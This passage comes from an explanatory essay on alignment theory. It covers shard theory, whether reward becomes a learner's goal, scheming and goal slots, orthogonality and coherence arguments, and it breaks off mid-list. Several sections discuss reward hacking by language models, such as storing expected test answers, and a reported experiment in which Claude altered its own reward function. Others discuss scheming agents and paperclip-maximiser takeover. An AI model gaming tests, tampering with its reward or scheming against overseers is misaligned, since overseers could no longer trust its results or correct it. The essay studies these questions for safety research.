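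Suppose the baby is choosing between juice and a friendly adult, and that each shard adds a number to the log-odds in favour of its own option. When she is hungry, the juice-shard adds 2 and the other shard adds 1, so the probability that she goes for the juice is $1/(1+e^{-(2-1)})$, or about 0.73. After a meal, the juice-shard adds only 0.5 while the other shard still adds 1, and the probability falls to about 0.38. The numbers the shards add describe how strongly each one influences her choice at that moment, not how good juice is.

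A utility function can reproduce this behaviour if it grades "juice while hungry" and "juice while full" as different outcomes, so choices that change with context don't by themselves show that an agent lacks one. The difference that matters to Pope and Turner is how the agent reaches its decision. A complete set of grades covers every possible outcome, including ones the agent has never encountered, whereas an influence exists only where past reinforcement has built it and may have no effect in a strange enough situation.

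Turner later concluded from this that an agent that searches for the plan with the highest grade will tend to find plans whose grades are mistakenly high, because overrating a plan moves it up the ranking. The baby's juice-shard makes her more likely to go for juice when juice comes to mind, but it does not search for whatever would activate it most strongly, so an error in a plan she never considers does no harm.

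Pope's own account of values does include some grading of plans. On AXRP, he described two parts to human values. The first is a bias in which plans come to mind. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. The second is the ability to compare plans and judge one better than another. People apply this ability only to the few plans they have thought of, and the bias has already shaped that list.

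Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope, pointed out that habit and ease also affect which plans come to mind, and asked how values differ from such influences. Pope answered that the main differences are whether other people endorse an influence and whether the person endorses it on reflection. Someone might want to remain a good person but not mind losing a preference for one programming language over another. This makes "value" narrower than "contextual influence on decisions", which also covers the language preference. The broader definition is easier to apply to a neural network because it doesn't require the network to reflect on itself.

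### One reward, worked through

The policy-gradient rule described earlier shows how a reward can build a contextual influence. Suppose an agent either grabs or does nothing. Its probability of grabbing is

$$\pi(\text{grab} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot x}}$$

where $x$ is a list of features that are each 1 when present and 0 when absent, and $w$ is a list of weights, one for each feature. There are two features, "juice visible" and "face visible". Both weights start at 0, so the agent grabs half the time whatever it sees. The step size and the reward are both 1.

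The agent sees juice and no face, so $x = (1, 0)$. It happens to grab and receives the reward. For a grab, the gradient of the log-probability is $(1 - \sigma(w \cdot x))\,x$, which makes the update

$$\Delta w = 1 \times 1 \times (1 - 0.5) \times (1, 0) = (0.5,\ 0)$$

The probability of grabbing when juice is visible rises to $\sigma(0.5)$, or about 0.62. When only a face is visible, it stays at $\sigma(0) = 0.50$. One reward has produced an influence that is active only when juice is visible, which is about the simplest possible subshard.

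If we add a third feature that is always 1, its weight acts like a bias, a parameter that most neural networks have. The rewarded grab now has $x = (1, 0, 1)$, and the update raises the weights for "juice visible" and for the always-on feature by 0.5 each. The probability of grabbing rises to $\sigma(1)$, or 0.73, with juice in view, and to $\sigma(0.5)$, or 0.62, with only a face in view, so the same reward has made the agent more inclined to grab in general.

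Later experience can teach the agent to treat the two situations differently. If the agent next grabs at the face and gets a reward of −1, the update lowers the weight for "face visible" and the always-on weight by about 0.38 each.

| State of the agent | Probability of grabbing, juice only | Probability of grabbing, face only |
|---|---|---|
| Before any reward | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two features, after one rewarded grab at juice | 0.62 | 0.50 |
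| Always-on feature added, after the same reward | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Always-on feature added, then one penalised grab at a face | 0.65 | 0.44 |

How contextual a value is therefore depends on which features the learner has and how its rewards differ between situations. A reward of 0 for grabbing at the face would have changed nothing under this rule, unless the engineers had also subtracted a baseline. Internal states work the same way. If an agent has separate features for "hungry" and "juice visible" and is rewarded once for grabbing when both are present, it will also grab somewhat more when it sees juice but isn't hungry. To learn to grab only when hungry and near juice, it would need further experience or a single feature for the combination.

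The example also shows that "reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it" is only an approximation. Before the first reward, the agent chose at random, and seeing juice had no effect on its choice. The update connected juice to grabbing because the two occurred together. Turner corrected himself on this point in a November 2022 edit to *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), his essay on what reward does to a learner. He had written that policy-gradient methods reinforce the computations that came before the reward, and he changed this to the weaker claim that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations.

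He still expects existing features to guide what a network learns. Someone who already runs from wolves and then meets a frightening bear can easily learn to run from large furry animals in general, because they already have most of the concept. The features in the worked example are fixed, but a neural network learns its own, so earlier rewards can affect how far later ones generalise.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

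The circuit in the baby's brain responds to sugar, but Pope and Turner expect her to end up valuing juice, not the circuit's activity. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner similarly argues that deep reinforcement learning will not generally produce agents whose main goal is their own reward signal. He also argues that reward should be understood as a number that determines how training changes the network, not as a utility function. He suggests calling it a "cognition-updater" because the word "reward" implies pleasure.

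To make the first claim testable, he defines a reward optimiser as an agent that, given the choice, reliably takes reward without completing its task rather than completing the task without reward. In his example, a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot learns to recognise rubbish, pick it up and put it away. It might later discover that the button causes the updates, but none of its learned behaviour is aimed at the button. If it understands that pressing the button would make it press buttons and leave rubbish lying around, its inclination to tidy gives it a reason not to press.

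Turner accepts that agents can come to value reward. Someone who eats pizza while thinking "this will be rewarding" may strengthen that thought along with the others they had at the time. He expects valuing reward to be secondary, because an agent usually learns to pursue ordinary things before it has any concept of reward.

Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. In the red-door maze, for example, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes, but people care about many other things.

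Some algorithms are proven to converge to the policy with the highest expected reward. Turner responds that these proofs assume conditions real agents cannot meet, such as trying every action in every situation. A learner that met them would learn to travel across the world to take cocaine if the reward were large enough. People can avoid addiction by never trying the drug, and an agent that avoids certain actions likewise never learns how rewarding they are.

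The claim that reward updates cognition follows fairly directly from the update rule, but the claim about what agents will value is a prediction. Turner later limited the scope of that prediction. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy using the rewards it has received, without using a world model to look ahead. A model-based method looks ahead and can choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Turner had already made an exception in the original essay for AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising expected reward.

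In *ML Interpretation Shard Theory* (2022), AI researcher Beren Millidge similarly argues that shard theory as a whole assumes a system that learns mainly by model-free reinforcement from many kinds of reward, and whose learning is "amortised". This means that training stores good responses in the network so that it needn't work them out again each time. A system that plans every action from scratch to maximise a given objective would not form shards. Millidge considers the assumption fairly safe because biological brains approximately satisfy it.

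The pseudonymous writer gwern objects that even the narrower claim is wrong, because a model-free method can train a network that does model-based learning internally. His example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no input learns to pull the left lever, and keeps pulling it if the reward moves to the right one. Suppose instead that the same method trains a network that has a memory and sees its past rewards, and that the reward keeps moving during training. This network learns to try the other lever after a few failures. It can do this with its parameters frozen, so it must have learned a general strategy for finding the rewarded lever. Others point to AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, which chooses moves by searching for those with the highest predicted value.

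These examples refute the idea that model-free training can only produce fixed habits. They do not show that the resulting policies would choose reward over their task, because in both cases doing the task well is the same as getting the reward. The only purpose of pulling a lever is the payout, and AlphaZero's model of the game includes no way to get the reward for winning without winning. Turner's definition requires a situation in which pursuing the task and pursuing the reward lead to different actions.

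Chan gives a better reason to expect reward-seeking. As developers train a system on more tasks, fewer things accompany reward in all of them. Tidying is rewarded in one task and solving mazes in another, but "do whatever earns reward" works in both. Training would strengthen that strategy in every task, much as each rewarded action strengthens the always-on feature in the worked example. *Reward is not the optimization target* concedes that broad training might reinforce reward-based thinking in this way. Turner answers that training favours the rewarded activities just as strongly, so a system could instead acquire many task-specific values.

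The question became more pressing when many language models learned to pass automatic tests of their code by unintended means, such as storing the expected answers instead of writing a working program. Researchers call this reward hacking. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed Turner's essay favourably, counts such behaviour by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a real example of reward-seeking, but he is unsure how strategic it will become.

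Turner replied in December 2025 that the term covers two behaviours. A model that games its specification finds an unintended way to score highly on a task, while a reward optimiser pursues the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by altering the program that calculates it. He thinks nearly all the cases observed so far are of the first kind. As evidence, he cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards altering its own reward function, which by his count it did in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

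This is evidence that those models had no strong drive to tamper with reward. It is weaker evidence about their goals more generally, because a model could choose actions for the sake of reward without tampering with the reward function. Turner acknowledges that researchers have no reliable test for whether a model is doing so. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do this" might only be using "reward" to mean doing well, imitating what it has read about AI, or pursuing reward as a means to something else.

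Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent would develop other values before it knew what reward was. That may be true of babies and of robots trained from scratch, but language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. A respondent in *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* thinks shard theory describes current language models fairly well, but expects more intelligent systems to form an accurate concept of reward and pursue it by default.

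### Too many free parameters

Even if rewards build shards as Pope and Turner describe, developers need to know which rewards build which shards. Charlie Steiner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters* that the theory leaves this open. He considers a plan in which developers train a world model, then use reinforcement learning on a chosen series of tasks to give the agent good values, as in Turner's proposal for an agent that values diamonds. Eventually the agent understands its own training and protects its values.

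Steiner says nobody knows how to make several of the choices this plan requires. If the training tasks are too simple, the agent can succeed without learning anything about people. If they become difficult too quickly, it may learn rules that are better than nothing but not what the developers intended. He compares this to teaching someone chess by having them play a very strong program and rewarding them for each piece they capture. They will learn to win pieces in the short term but still lose the game. Developers also have to decide whom the agent should help, over what period, and how to reward its choices in moral dilemmas.

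Timing is also a problem. An agent that begins to protect its values too early may preserve crude values it learned at the start of training, while one that begins too late may already have learned to exploit mistakes in the reward. Steiner currently sees no way to predict when this change will happen or to control it.

Turner replied that he had raised many of the same questions, and that the choices may matter less than Steiner thinks. If agents readily pick up many values, some of which involve caring about people, a wide range of training schemes might work, but he agreed that knowing they would work requires more research. Another supporter of the approach argued that any broadly humane set of values would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, and that developers could settle the finer choices as they went.

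Steiner answered that a method can tolerate only a certain range of mistakes, and nobody knows what range developers' choices will fall in. Suppose a plan involves ten independent choices and developers have a 90 per cent chance of getting each one right. They would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time. Turner's reply amounts to a hope that each chance is much closer to 100 per cent. The juice example can't settle this, because Pope and Turner chose the reward and the resulting value together. A better test would be to predict an agent's values from its training before examining its behaviour. Steiner proposes such experiments in video games and simulated robots, and Turner had suggested similar ones.

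### The heritability of human values

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, criticised the theory's account of humans in October 2022. In studies of twins and other relatives, genetic differences explain a substantial part of the variation in many human traits, including political attitudes. Miller argues that this conflicts with a theory in which genes supply only simple reward circuits and a general ability to learn.

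In reply to a similar objection, Turner argued that a trait can be heritable without being written into the genome. Mathematical ability is heritable, but he doubts that genes contain any mathematics. They might affect how neurons initially connect in the brain regions that people later use for mathematics. Genetic differences in the reward circuits could have a similar effect on values. If one baby's circuit responds to sugar twice as strongly as another's, the two may develop different juice-shards even in the same home. Steven Byrnes adds that innate rewards can change with age, as the sex drive does at puberty, so a value that appears late could still have a partly genetic cause.

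Heritability figures alone don't show which of these explanations is right, because they measure how much variation is associated with genetic differences, not how genes produce it. But they count against any version of the theory in which a person's experiences alone determine their values. The objection is weaker for neural networks, which have no genome and whose developers choose the rewards.

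## The case that goals cannot be separated from skills

Engineers can build a system whose goal is separate from its skills. In a classical planning program, the world model, planner and reward function are separate parts, so replacing the reward function makes the program pursue a different goal equally well. Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that this flexibility takes a lot of computation, so there is little reason to expect ordinary training to produce it. Belrose and Pope's *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* relies on his argument to reject the idea of a "goal slot", a separate part of a trained system that holds its goal.

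Millidge asked whether a single agent, once running, could switch from one goal to any other without losing its skill. Millidge was not disputing the orthogonality thesis, which is about which agents are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* states it as the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents can exist with any kind of goal.

### What an exchangeable goal costs

A planner that can serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for its current goal, because that information might be useful for the next one. It also can't save time by storing answers to problems that recur under its current goal, since those answers may be wrong for another goal.

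For example, a navigation program for a town with 1,024 junctions and about 2,000 roads stores the whole map and searches it for every trip. Naming a junction takes 10 bits, so listing the two ends of every road takes about 40,000 bits. A commuter who has memorised the way from home to the office only has to remember which road to take at each of 20 junctions. Each choice is between at most four roads and takes 2 bits, so the whole route takes 40 bits.

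Changing the program's destination means replacing 10 bits, the name of one junction, with the name of another. The commuter has to learn a new route and, without a map, can learn it only by driving around. The commuter's list of turns has no entry for "the office". The same 40 bits encode both the commuter's goal and skill, and changing a few of them would usually get the commuter lost.

A more capable driver might know which way to turn for the office from every junction in town. This knowledge takes 2,048 bits to store and lets the driver recover from a detour, but it still only helps the driver reach the office.

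| | Program with a map | Driver who can reach the office from anywhere | Commuter with one route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | About 40,000 bits | 2,048 bits | 40 bits |
| Work for a 20-junction trip | Search of up to 1,024 junctions | 20 recollections | 20 recollections |
| Cost of a new destination | 10 bits | Up to 1,024 new turns to learn | A new route to learn |

Much of reinforcement learning produces systems like the driver in the middle column, and a policy trained for one reward may perform very badly on another. Millidge adds that the original deep Q-learning programs were even more specialised, because they learned only what mattered for their one reward.

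The lists save less space as the number of goals increases. A driver with separate lists for 20 destinations stores about 41,000 bits, slightly more than the map takes, and lists for every destination would take about 2.1 million bits. The lists still save time on each trip. The efficiency argument is therefore strong for a system with one task but much weaker for a system with many.

Millidge presents the loss of performance that comes with generality as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no method outperforms the others on average across every possible problem, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. But nobody needs an AI system to be good at every possible problem, and most of those problems have no pattern. Realistic goals have a lot in common, since most of them require knowing how objects move and how people react. The theorem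 doesn't settle how much performance a system would lose by being able to pursue all of these goals.

Millidge himself describes a trade-off with many intermediate points. He thinks humans and trained networks are both partly modular. He does not estimate how steeply the penalty for flexibility rises for very capable systems, which he considers the important question.

### Agents that serve many goals

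Belrose and Pope add that engineers usually get better results by training a whole network for a task than by assembling one from separately trained modules. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, replied that a system can become modular even if nobody trains its modules separately, since evolution selected whole organisms and they ended up very modular. One of the authors answered that modularity is too vague a concept to be useful here.

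Wentworth also argued that there is a reason for capable systems to develop general-purpose search, meaning the ability to take any problem from a broad class and solve it. People solve a large problem by breaking it into smaller ones and using the same abilities on each. Someone opening a restaurant can use the same kind of planning to find premises and to get a licence. One procedure that accepts many goals can take less space than a separate one for each, as the map does once there are enough destinations. If networks generalise well because training favours compact solutions, training might favour this one too.

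He was not confident about this. He doubted that general-purpose search is the more compact solution in current architectures, and expected most of the danger to come from other architectures. Turner is more dismissive. He considers the argument that training selects for goal-directed systems because they perform well, and doubts that it provides more than one bit of evidence for scheming, which would double the odds.

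Even if Wentworth is right, a search procedure that accepts temporary goals is different from a component that holds a system's final goal. Something still has to choose the temporary goals. In shard theory, that could be many contextual influences, each of which sometimes uses the search procedure. One could give the procedure a new temporary goal, but there would be no single place to write in a new final goal for the system.

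Language models can reuse the same skills for very different goals. A user can ask a model to plan a holiday and then to find a bug in a program, without any change to its parameters. The prompt works much like the extra input $g$ of a goal-conditioned policy. One reader of Millidge's argument observed that these models are good at pursuing any goal that is plausible given their training data, which includes most goals that a person might have. This is an exception to the claim that goals and skills can't be separated. It is still compatible with the argument that flexibility takes extra resources, because a model that gets a different task in every training example needs that flexibility to do well.

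Some influences on a model's decisions persist when the prompt changes. If a user asks for help with a burglary, the model may refuse because of a tendency that comes from its parameters. Any tendency to flatter the user also comes from the parameters, and it can affect the model's answers on any task. The prompt therefore acts as a slot for instructed tasks but not for standing values. The simplicity argument is about standing values, because a schemer's goal would have to persist from one prompt to the next and give the model a reason to carry out each instruction.

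However, instructed goals are enough to create some serious risks. Turner worries about people turning language models into agents and instructing them to carry out large projects, which would be dangerous even if the models had no goals of their own. He also limits his doubts about scheming to models that developers train on text and then lightly adjust using human feedback, and excludes systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous agents.

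### Goal realism and goal reductionism

Belrose and Pope also question what they call "goal realism", the view that an inner goal is a distinct cause that explains a system's behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals summarises patterns of behaviour and does not name a separate inner cause. On this view, an AI learns many context-dependent habits, and people may find it convenient to describe these by saying it has a goal. A self-aware AI might describe itself the same way, but the habits would come before the description. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and Paul and Patricia Churchland hold related views about human minds.

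The dispute matters here because goal realism, if true, might support the counting argument by making goals the right things to count. Belrose later wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the attack on goal realism was a fallback, unnecessary for readers who already reject the principle of indifference. Belrose had not meant to deny that some AIs are well described as having goals, but called goals "somewhat useful fictions" that mislead people who take them too seriously.

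One argument for treating behaviour as more basic than goals is that a system's goal can't change without changing what the system would do in some possible situation. A change in goal that had no such effect would make no practical difference. Philosophers call this relation supervenience (goals supervene on behaviour) and often take it as a sign that behaviour is more basic.

But a room's temperature also can't change without changing what some possible thermometer would show, and it still explains the readings. Belrose and Pope concede that their argument is not airtight, because a reductionist could identify goals with brain states. Wentworth similarly pointed out that goals might reduce to some internal mechanism. Such a goal would consist of ordinary physical parts and could still cause behaviour.

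Wentworth compared part of their position to behaviourism, the school of psychology that tried to explain behaviour without referring to inner states. He said psychologists had good reasons to abandon it, and he expected those reasons to apply to language models. One of the authors replied that the case for behaviourism is much stronger for AI, because training algorithms directly make some actions more likely and others less likely.

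This is a fair description of the policy-gradient update. But two networks that behave identically throughout training can behave differently afterwards because they work differently inside.

Belrose and Pope say the practical advantage of reductionism is that it lets researchers predict an AI's goals from its training data. They regard nearly all training as a form of imitation. Even in reinforcement learning, the network learns to repeat examples that did better than expected and to avoid those that did worse. If the examples show someone pursuing a goal, the network's behaviour will show it too. They accept that when the examples contain conflicting goals, nobody knows which will have more influence in unfamiliar situations. This is a large gap, because the dispute about scheming is mostly about such situations.

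They also call theories about an AI's hidden motives unfalsifiable. One respondent objected that this would be true only if researchers never developed tools that could show whether such motives exist.

### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope argue that even if a network contains an explicit objective and a procedure that searches for ways to achieve it, the objective might be a poor guide to the network's behaviour. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes several plans for an operation. A second network, a classifier, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. The system's behaviour depends on the plans the language model tends to propose as well as on the classifier's scores. Belrose and Pope compare the inner objective to evidence that adjusts the language model's prior probabilities.

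When $N$ is very large, they expect the system to find plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as having staff clean the operating theatre constantly and never perform the surgery. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's managers into cancelling operations. The classifier learned from records of past medical plans, so the highest-scoring plans would be full of whatever distinguished safe plans in those records. Replacing a mention of blackmail with another mention of cleaning would improve the score.

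The effect of $N$ is easy to calculate. If the language model proposes a particular plan with probability $p$, and the classifier rates that plan better than any other, the system chooses it with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

Suppose the language model produces the endless-cleaning plan once in every 1,000 proposals, and this plan has the best score. The system then chooses it about 1 per cent of the time with 10 proposals, 63 per cent of the time with 1,000, and almost always with 10,000. One would therefore predict the system's behaviour mainly from the language model when there are 10 proposals, and from the classifier when there are 10,000.

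The example therefore doesn't show that inner objectives are irrelevant. An objective has little influence when the search is weak, but when the search is strong, the system pursues the score it calculates, which may differ from what people call it. A hospital that cleans for ever is minimising its classifier's output, so "minimise lawsuits" is a poor description of its objective.

The more reassuring conclusion, that the system wouldn't scheme, depends partly on the language model staying the same. If the model proposes the blackmail plan once in a trillion attempts, even a system that considers 10,000 proposals per run would choose that plan at most about once in 100 million runs. However, some systems learn from their own searches. A critic of the argument cited AlphaZero, which starts with random moves and becomes superhuman through planning.

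Suppose the hospital's engineers repeatedly retrained the language model to propose each plan as often as the system had chosen it, with the system choosing from 1,000 proposals each time. If the blackmail plan scored best, its probability would rise about a thousandfold per round, and the system would choose it 63 per cent of the time in the fourth round. In practice, a plan this rare would hardly ever come up in the first round, so the system would have to reach it through less extreme plans that also scored well.

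The conclusion also depends on what the score measures. There is no reason to expect a classifier that responds to the wording of plans to favour blackmail. But an objective that used a world model to predict whether anyone would sue might favour it, because blackmail could actually prevent lawsuits.

Belrose and Pope acknowledge that a real inner optimiser would be very unlikely to pick from random proposals in a single step. They argue that it would still use an internal score to select among computations, and that any biases in its search would separate its behaviour from the score even further. That may be true of a crude search, but a better search would reduce the separation. Wentworth agreed that an inner objective might not correspond neatly to anything in the world, but expected learning to make it roughly match real features.

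### The frog and the fly

The philosopher Jerry Fodor used the example of a frog to attack the theory of natural selection. The frog snaps at small black dots, which in its environment are usually flies. A frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at black dots would catch the same number of flies, so natural selection can't favour one aim over the other. Fodor still thought the frog must have one aim or the other, and he concluded that something was wrong with the theory. The red-door maze has the same structure, with "door" in place of "fly" and "red thing" in place of "black dot".

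Belrose and Pope endorse the philosopher Alex Rosenberg's reply that Fodor was wrong to assume the frog has an inner goal with perfectly precise content. Representations in real brains are fuzzy, and there may be no fact about whether the frog is after flies or dots. Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to AI training, arguing that gradient descent only needs to produce a system that behaves well in all the situations it is likely to encounter, which is easier than installing exactly the right inner goal.

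This is a good answer to Fodor, but it doesn't make an AI's behaviour in new situations safe. Suppose someone puts the frog in a tank and flicks black pellets past it. Even if the frog has no precise goal, its nervous system determines whether it snaps at them. We can't predict this from its ancestors' success at catching flies alone. A reductionist can stop asking what the frog really wants, but still has to predict what it will do when the dots it sees aren't flies.

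One respondent gave human birth rates as a counterexample. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving children, but the average number of children per woman had fallen to 0.78 in South Korea and 1.0 in China. One of the authors replied that the modern world was not a relevant scenario for evolution. The respondent objected that people had encountered the modern world, so "relevant" must cover fewer situations than "likely to encounter". AI developers face the same difficulty if their systems change the world in ways the training data did not cover.

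Belrose agrees that the question is whether good behaviour in training generalises, and thinks language models provide strong evidence that it will carry over to unfamiliar domains. This argument rests on experience with AI systems and would be just as strong if goal realism were true.

Humans are also a difficult case for the reductionist argument. People sometimes misrepresent their intentions to an employer or an examiner to get something later. If they can do this without a goal slot, the absence of a slot in an AI doesn't rule out scheming. Belrose expects future AIs to be much better aligned than people because developers have far more control over AIs than anyone has over other people, but this reason for optimism doesn't depend on what goals are.

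### Selection against simple goals

Another argument is that competition would remove simple, arbitrary goals from advanced agents even if training had produced them.

This argument depends on how one reads the orthogonality thesis. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, an agent of almost any intelligence could "in principle" have almost any final goal. Jessica Taylor's *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024) notes that "in principle" is ambiguous, because every combination of intelligence and goal might be possible while some are much more natural and likely than others. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* objects that people move between the claim that a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal and the claim that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice, even though evidence for the first is not evidence for the second.

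In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026), the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant agent could care only about paperclips but denies that training and competition are likely to produce one. Such an agent would have to keep track of what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changed, and resist changes to itself that would make its motivations more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence and keeping their options open would have to do neither, so they would tend to win. Lumpenspace, who draws on the philosopher Nick Land, doesn't expect the winners to be kind to humans.

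Lumpenspace accepts that an agent that wants paperclips can pursue intelligence as a means of making more of them, but argues that, over time, competition tests whether an agent's whole set of motivations holds up as its understanding changes. The strength of this argument depends on how large the paperclip agent's disadvantage is, which lumpenspace doesn't estimate. If two groups of agents started at the same size and grew by 10 per cent and 9.9 per cent a year, the faster group would be only about 2.5 times as large after 1,000 years. A small disadvantage would matter eventually, but the slower group could do a great deal in the meantime.

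Competition doesn't always favour intelligence either. One critic pointed out that thinking uses energy, so selection works against intelligence unless its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. The critic suggested that the eventual winners might be simple machines that copy themselves across space and consume whatever energy they find. Others answered that the benefits of intelligence are often many times greater than the energy it uses, as they have been for humans.

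Lumpenspace also finds it implausible that an agent could be reflective enough to outwit all its rivals without noticing that its goal is an accident of training. A reader replied that the agent could notice this and not care. People know that their values came from evolution, and most still care about their children and friends.

Another respondent argued that competition is irrelevant to the thesis. Arbital defines the strong form as the claim that creating an intelligent agent to pursue a given goal adds no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The respondent read this as a claim about what a designer who fully understood intelligence could build, and thought it obvious that competition makes some goals more likely than others. This defends the thesis but does not refute lumpenspace's main claim, because the dispute about scheming concerns the systems that training actually produces.

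Lumpenspace considers the strongest objection to be that an agent with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, only has to win once if it can then prevent any rival from arising. Lumpenspace answers that staying in control would be very difficult and would itself favor greater intelligence. But the agent could become more intelligent in order to make more paperclips, and it would have no competitors left to penalize it for having that goal.

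Millidge holds that a system saves effort by specialising in its goal, whereas lumpenspace's selection argument is that a narrow goal burdens a very capable system. Both could be right if specialisation helps limited systems and handicaps very general ones. But competition between finished agents starts only after training. A schemer that wants paperclips and one that wants stamps could earn the same reward throughout training, so later competition would not stop gradient descent from producing either.

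## The case that contextual values become coherent

An agent could start with many contextual values and still come to pursue one consistent goal. Inconsistent choices can waste resources, so training might remove them. If shards often conflict, a fixed compromise might serve all of them better. An agent that thinks about its own values might also replace a long list of them with a few simple principles. Each of these arguments has its own assumptions, so one could fail to apply to an agent even if the others do.

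### Money pumps

Suppose an agent prefers sweets to fruit at night and fruit to sweets by day, and will pay one cent to swap what it has for what it prefers. A trader can then run what economists call a money pump, giving the agent sweets for its fruit every night and fruit for its sweets every morning. The agent pays two cents a day, or $7.30 a year, and after each morning's trade it has the same fruit as the morning before.

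Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) uses money pumps to explain why he expects advanced AI systems to look like expected-utility maximisers. In one example, someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. Given a mushroom slice, they pay a penny to change it for pineapple, then accept free changes to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the original slice and one penny less. This strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (keeping the slice) is better in some respect the person cares about and worse in none. No utility function over toppings can represent these preferences, because no three numbers can be ranked in a circle.

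Inconsistent exchange rates cause similar losses. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then trades one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends up with one orange and five apples, because she bought oranges at four apples each and sold them for less. An agent whose shards gain and lose influence as the situation changes could easily trade like this.

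The same can happen with risk. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. Let $u_0$, $u_1$ and $u_5$ be the utilities of winning nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Choosing the certain million requires

$$u_1 > 0.9\,u_5 + 0.1\,u_0$$

and choosing the 45 per cent chance requires

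$$0.45\,u_5 + 0.55\,u_0 > 0.5\,u_1 + 0.5\,u_0$$

Subtracting $0.5\,u_0$ from both sides of the lower inequality and doubling gives $0.9\,u_5 + 0.1\,u_0 > u_1$, which contradicts the upper inequality. Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a money pump with a coin and a switch. The person gets nothing if the coin lands heads, but if it lands tails they get whichever prize the switch selects, either the certain million or the 90 per cent chance of five million. Before the toss they pay a penny to select the gamble, and after tails they pay another penny to switch back.

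Yudkowsky describes these cases as intuitive demonstrations, not proofs. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but adds that people might be unable to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more capable machine. His conclusion is about how an observer can describe an agent's choices. A hospital administrator who saves as many lives as possible on a fixed budget will act as if every life has the same price, perhaps funding whatever costs less than $500,000 per life saved. The administrator doesn't need to have that figure in mind, so an agent can be coherent in this sense without a dedicated part that stores its goal.

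### Outcomes that include the context

The agent with the fruit and sweets may not have lost anything. Suppose it eats what it has, and values fruit by day and sweets at night at five cents each and the other combinations at nothing. Swapping gives it ten cents' worth of enjoyment a day for two cents, while keeping the fruit would be free but give it only five cents' worth. A utility function can count fruit by day and fruit at night as different outcomes, just as it can with juice for a hungry baby and juice for a full one, and the agent maximises that function when it pays the trader to swap.

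Now suppose the agent is choosing what a shop will deliver on Saturday at noon. It starts on Sunday afternoon with fruit on order, pays a cent each night to change the order to sweets, and pays another cent each morning to change it back. By Saturday it has paid 12 cents for fruit it could have had for nothing. The time of day changes what the agent wants for the same future meal, and describing the meal differently doesn't remove the loss. A money pump therefore works on contextual values when the context changes how the agent ranks a later outcome, but not when the context is part of the outcome.

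Even in the delivery case, an agent with some foresight would have no reason to pay at night, because it would know that it will change the order back in the morning. Its two preferences would still conflict, and the morning one would win only because Saturday morning is the last chance to change the order.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a more general objection, which *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises in a reply to him. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns 1 to its exact history of twitches and 0 to every other history. The reply accepts this logic but argues that Shah misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

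Katja Grace considers the same problem in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. A traveller who pays to fly out and back ends up at home with less money, but the airline hasn't tricked them, because they wanted the trip. Grace replies to Shah that the pressure towards coherence acts on the preferences an agent actually has. If Alice wants more apples and more oranges, her losses give her a reason to change how she trades, even though an agent with different preferences could have enjoyed every exchange.

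A defender of Yudkowsky's argument replied to Shah that reinforcement learning would remove any preference for going round in circles, since wasting time and energy reduces reward. Another respondent pointed out that this assumes training makes the agent care about outcomes. The respondent expected that to be true of powerful AI systems, but the coherence arguments don't establish it. This seems right, and it limits how far the pressure towards coherence can change shards. Training penalises inconsistencies that reduce reward in the situations it covers. If developers reward an agent for eating sweets at night and fruit by day, training will strengthen that contextual preference.

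### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects to a different step. People often cite "coherence theorems" as proof that an agent must either behave like an expected-utility maximiser or risk using dominated strategies. Thornley examined the cited theorems and found that none proves this.

The best known is the theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under this theorem, an observer can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

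- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
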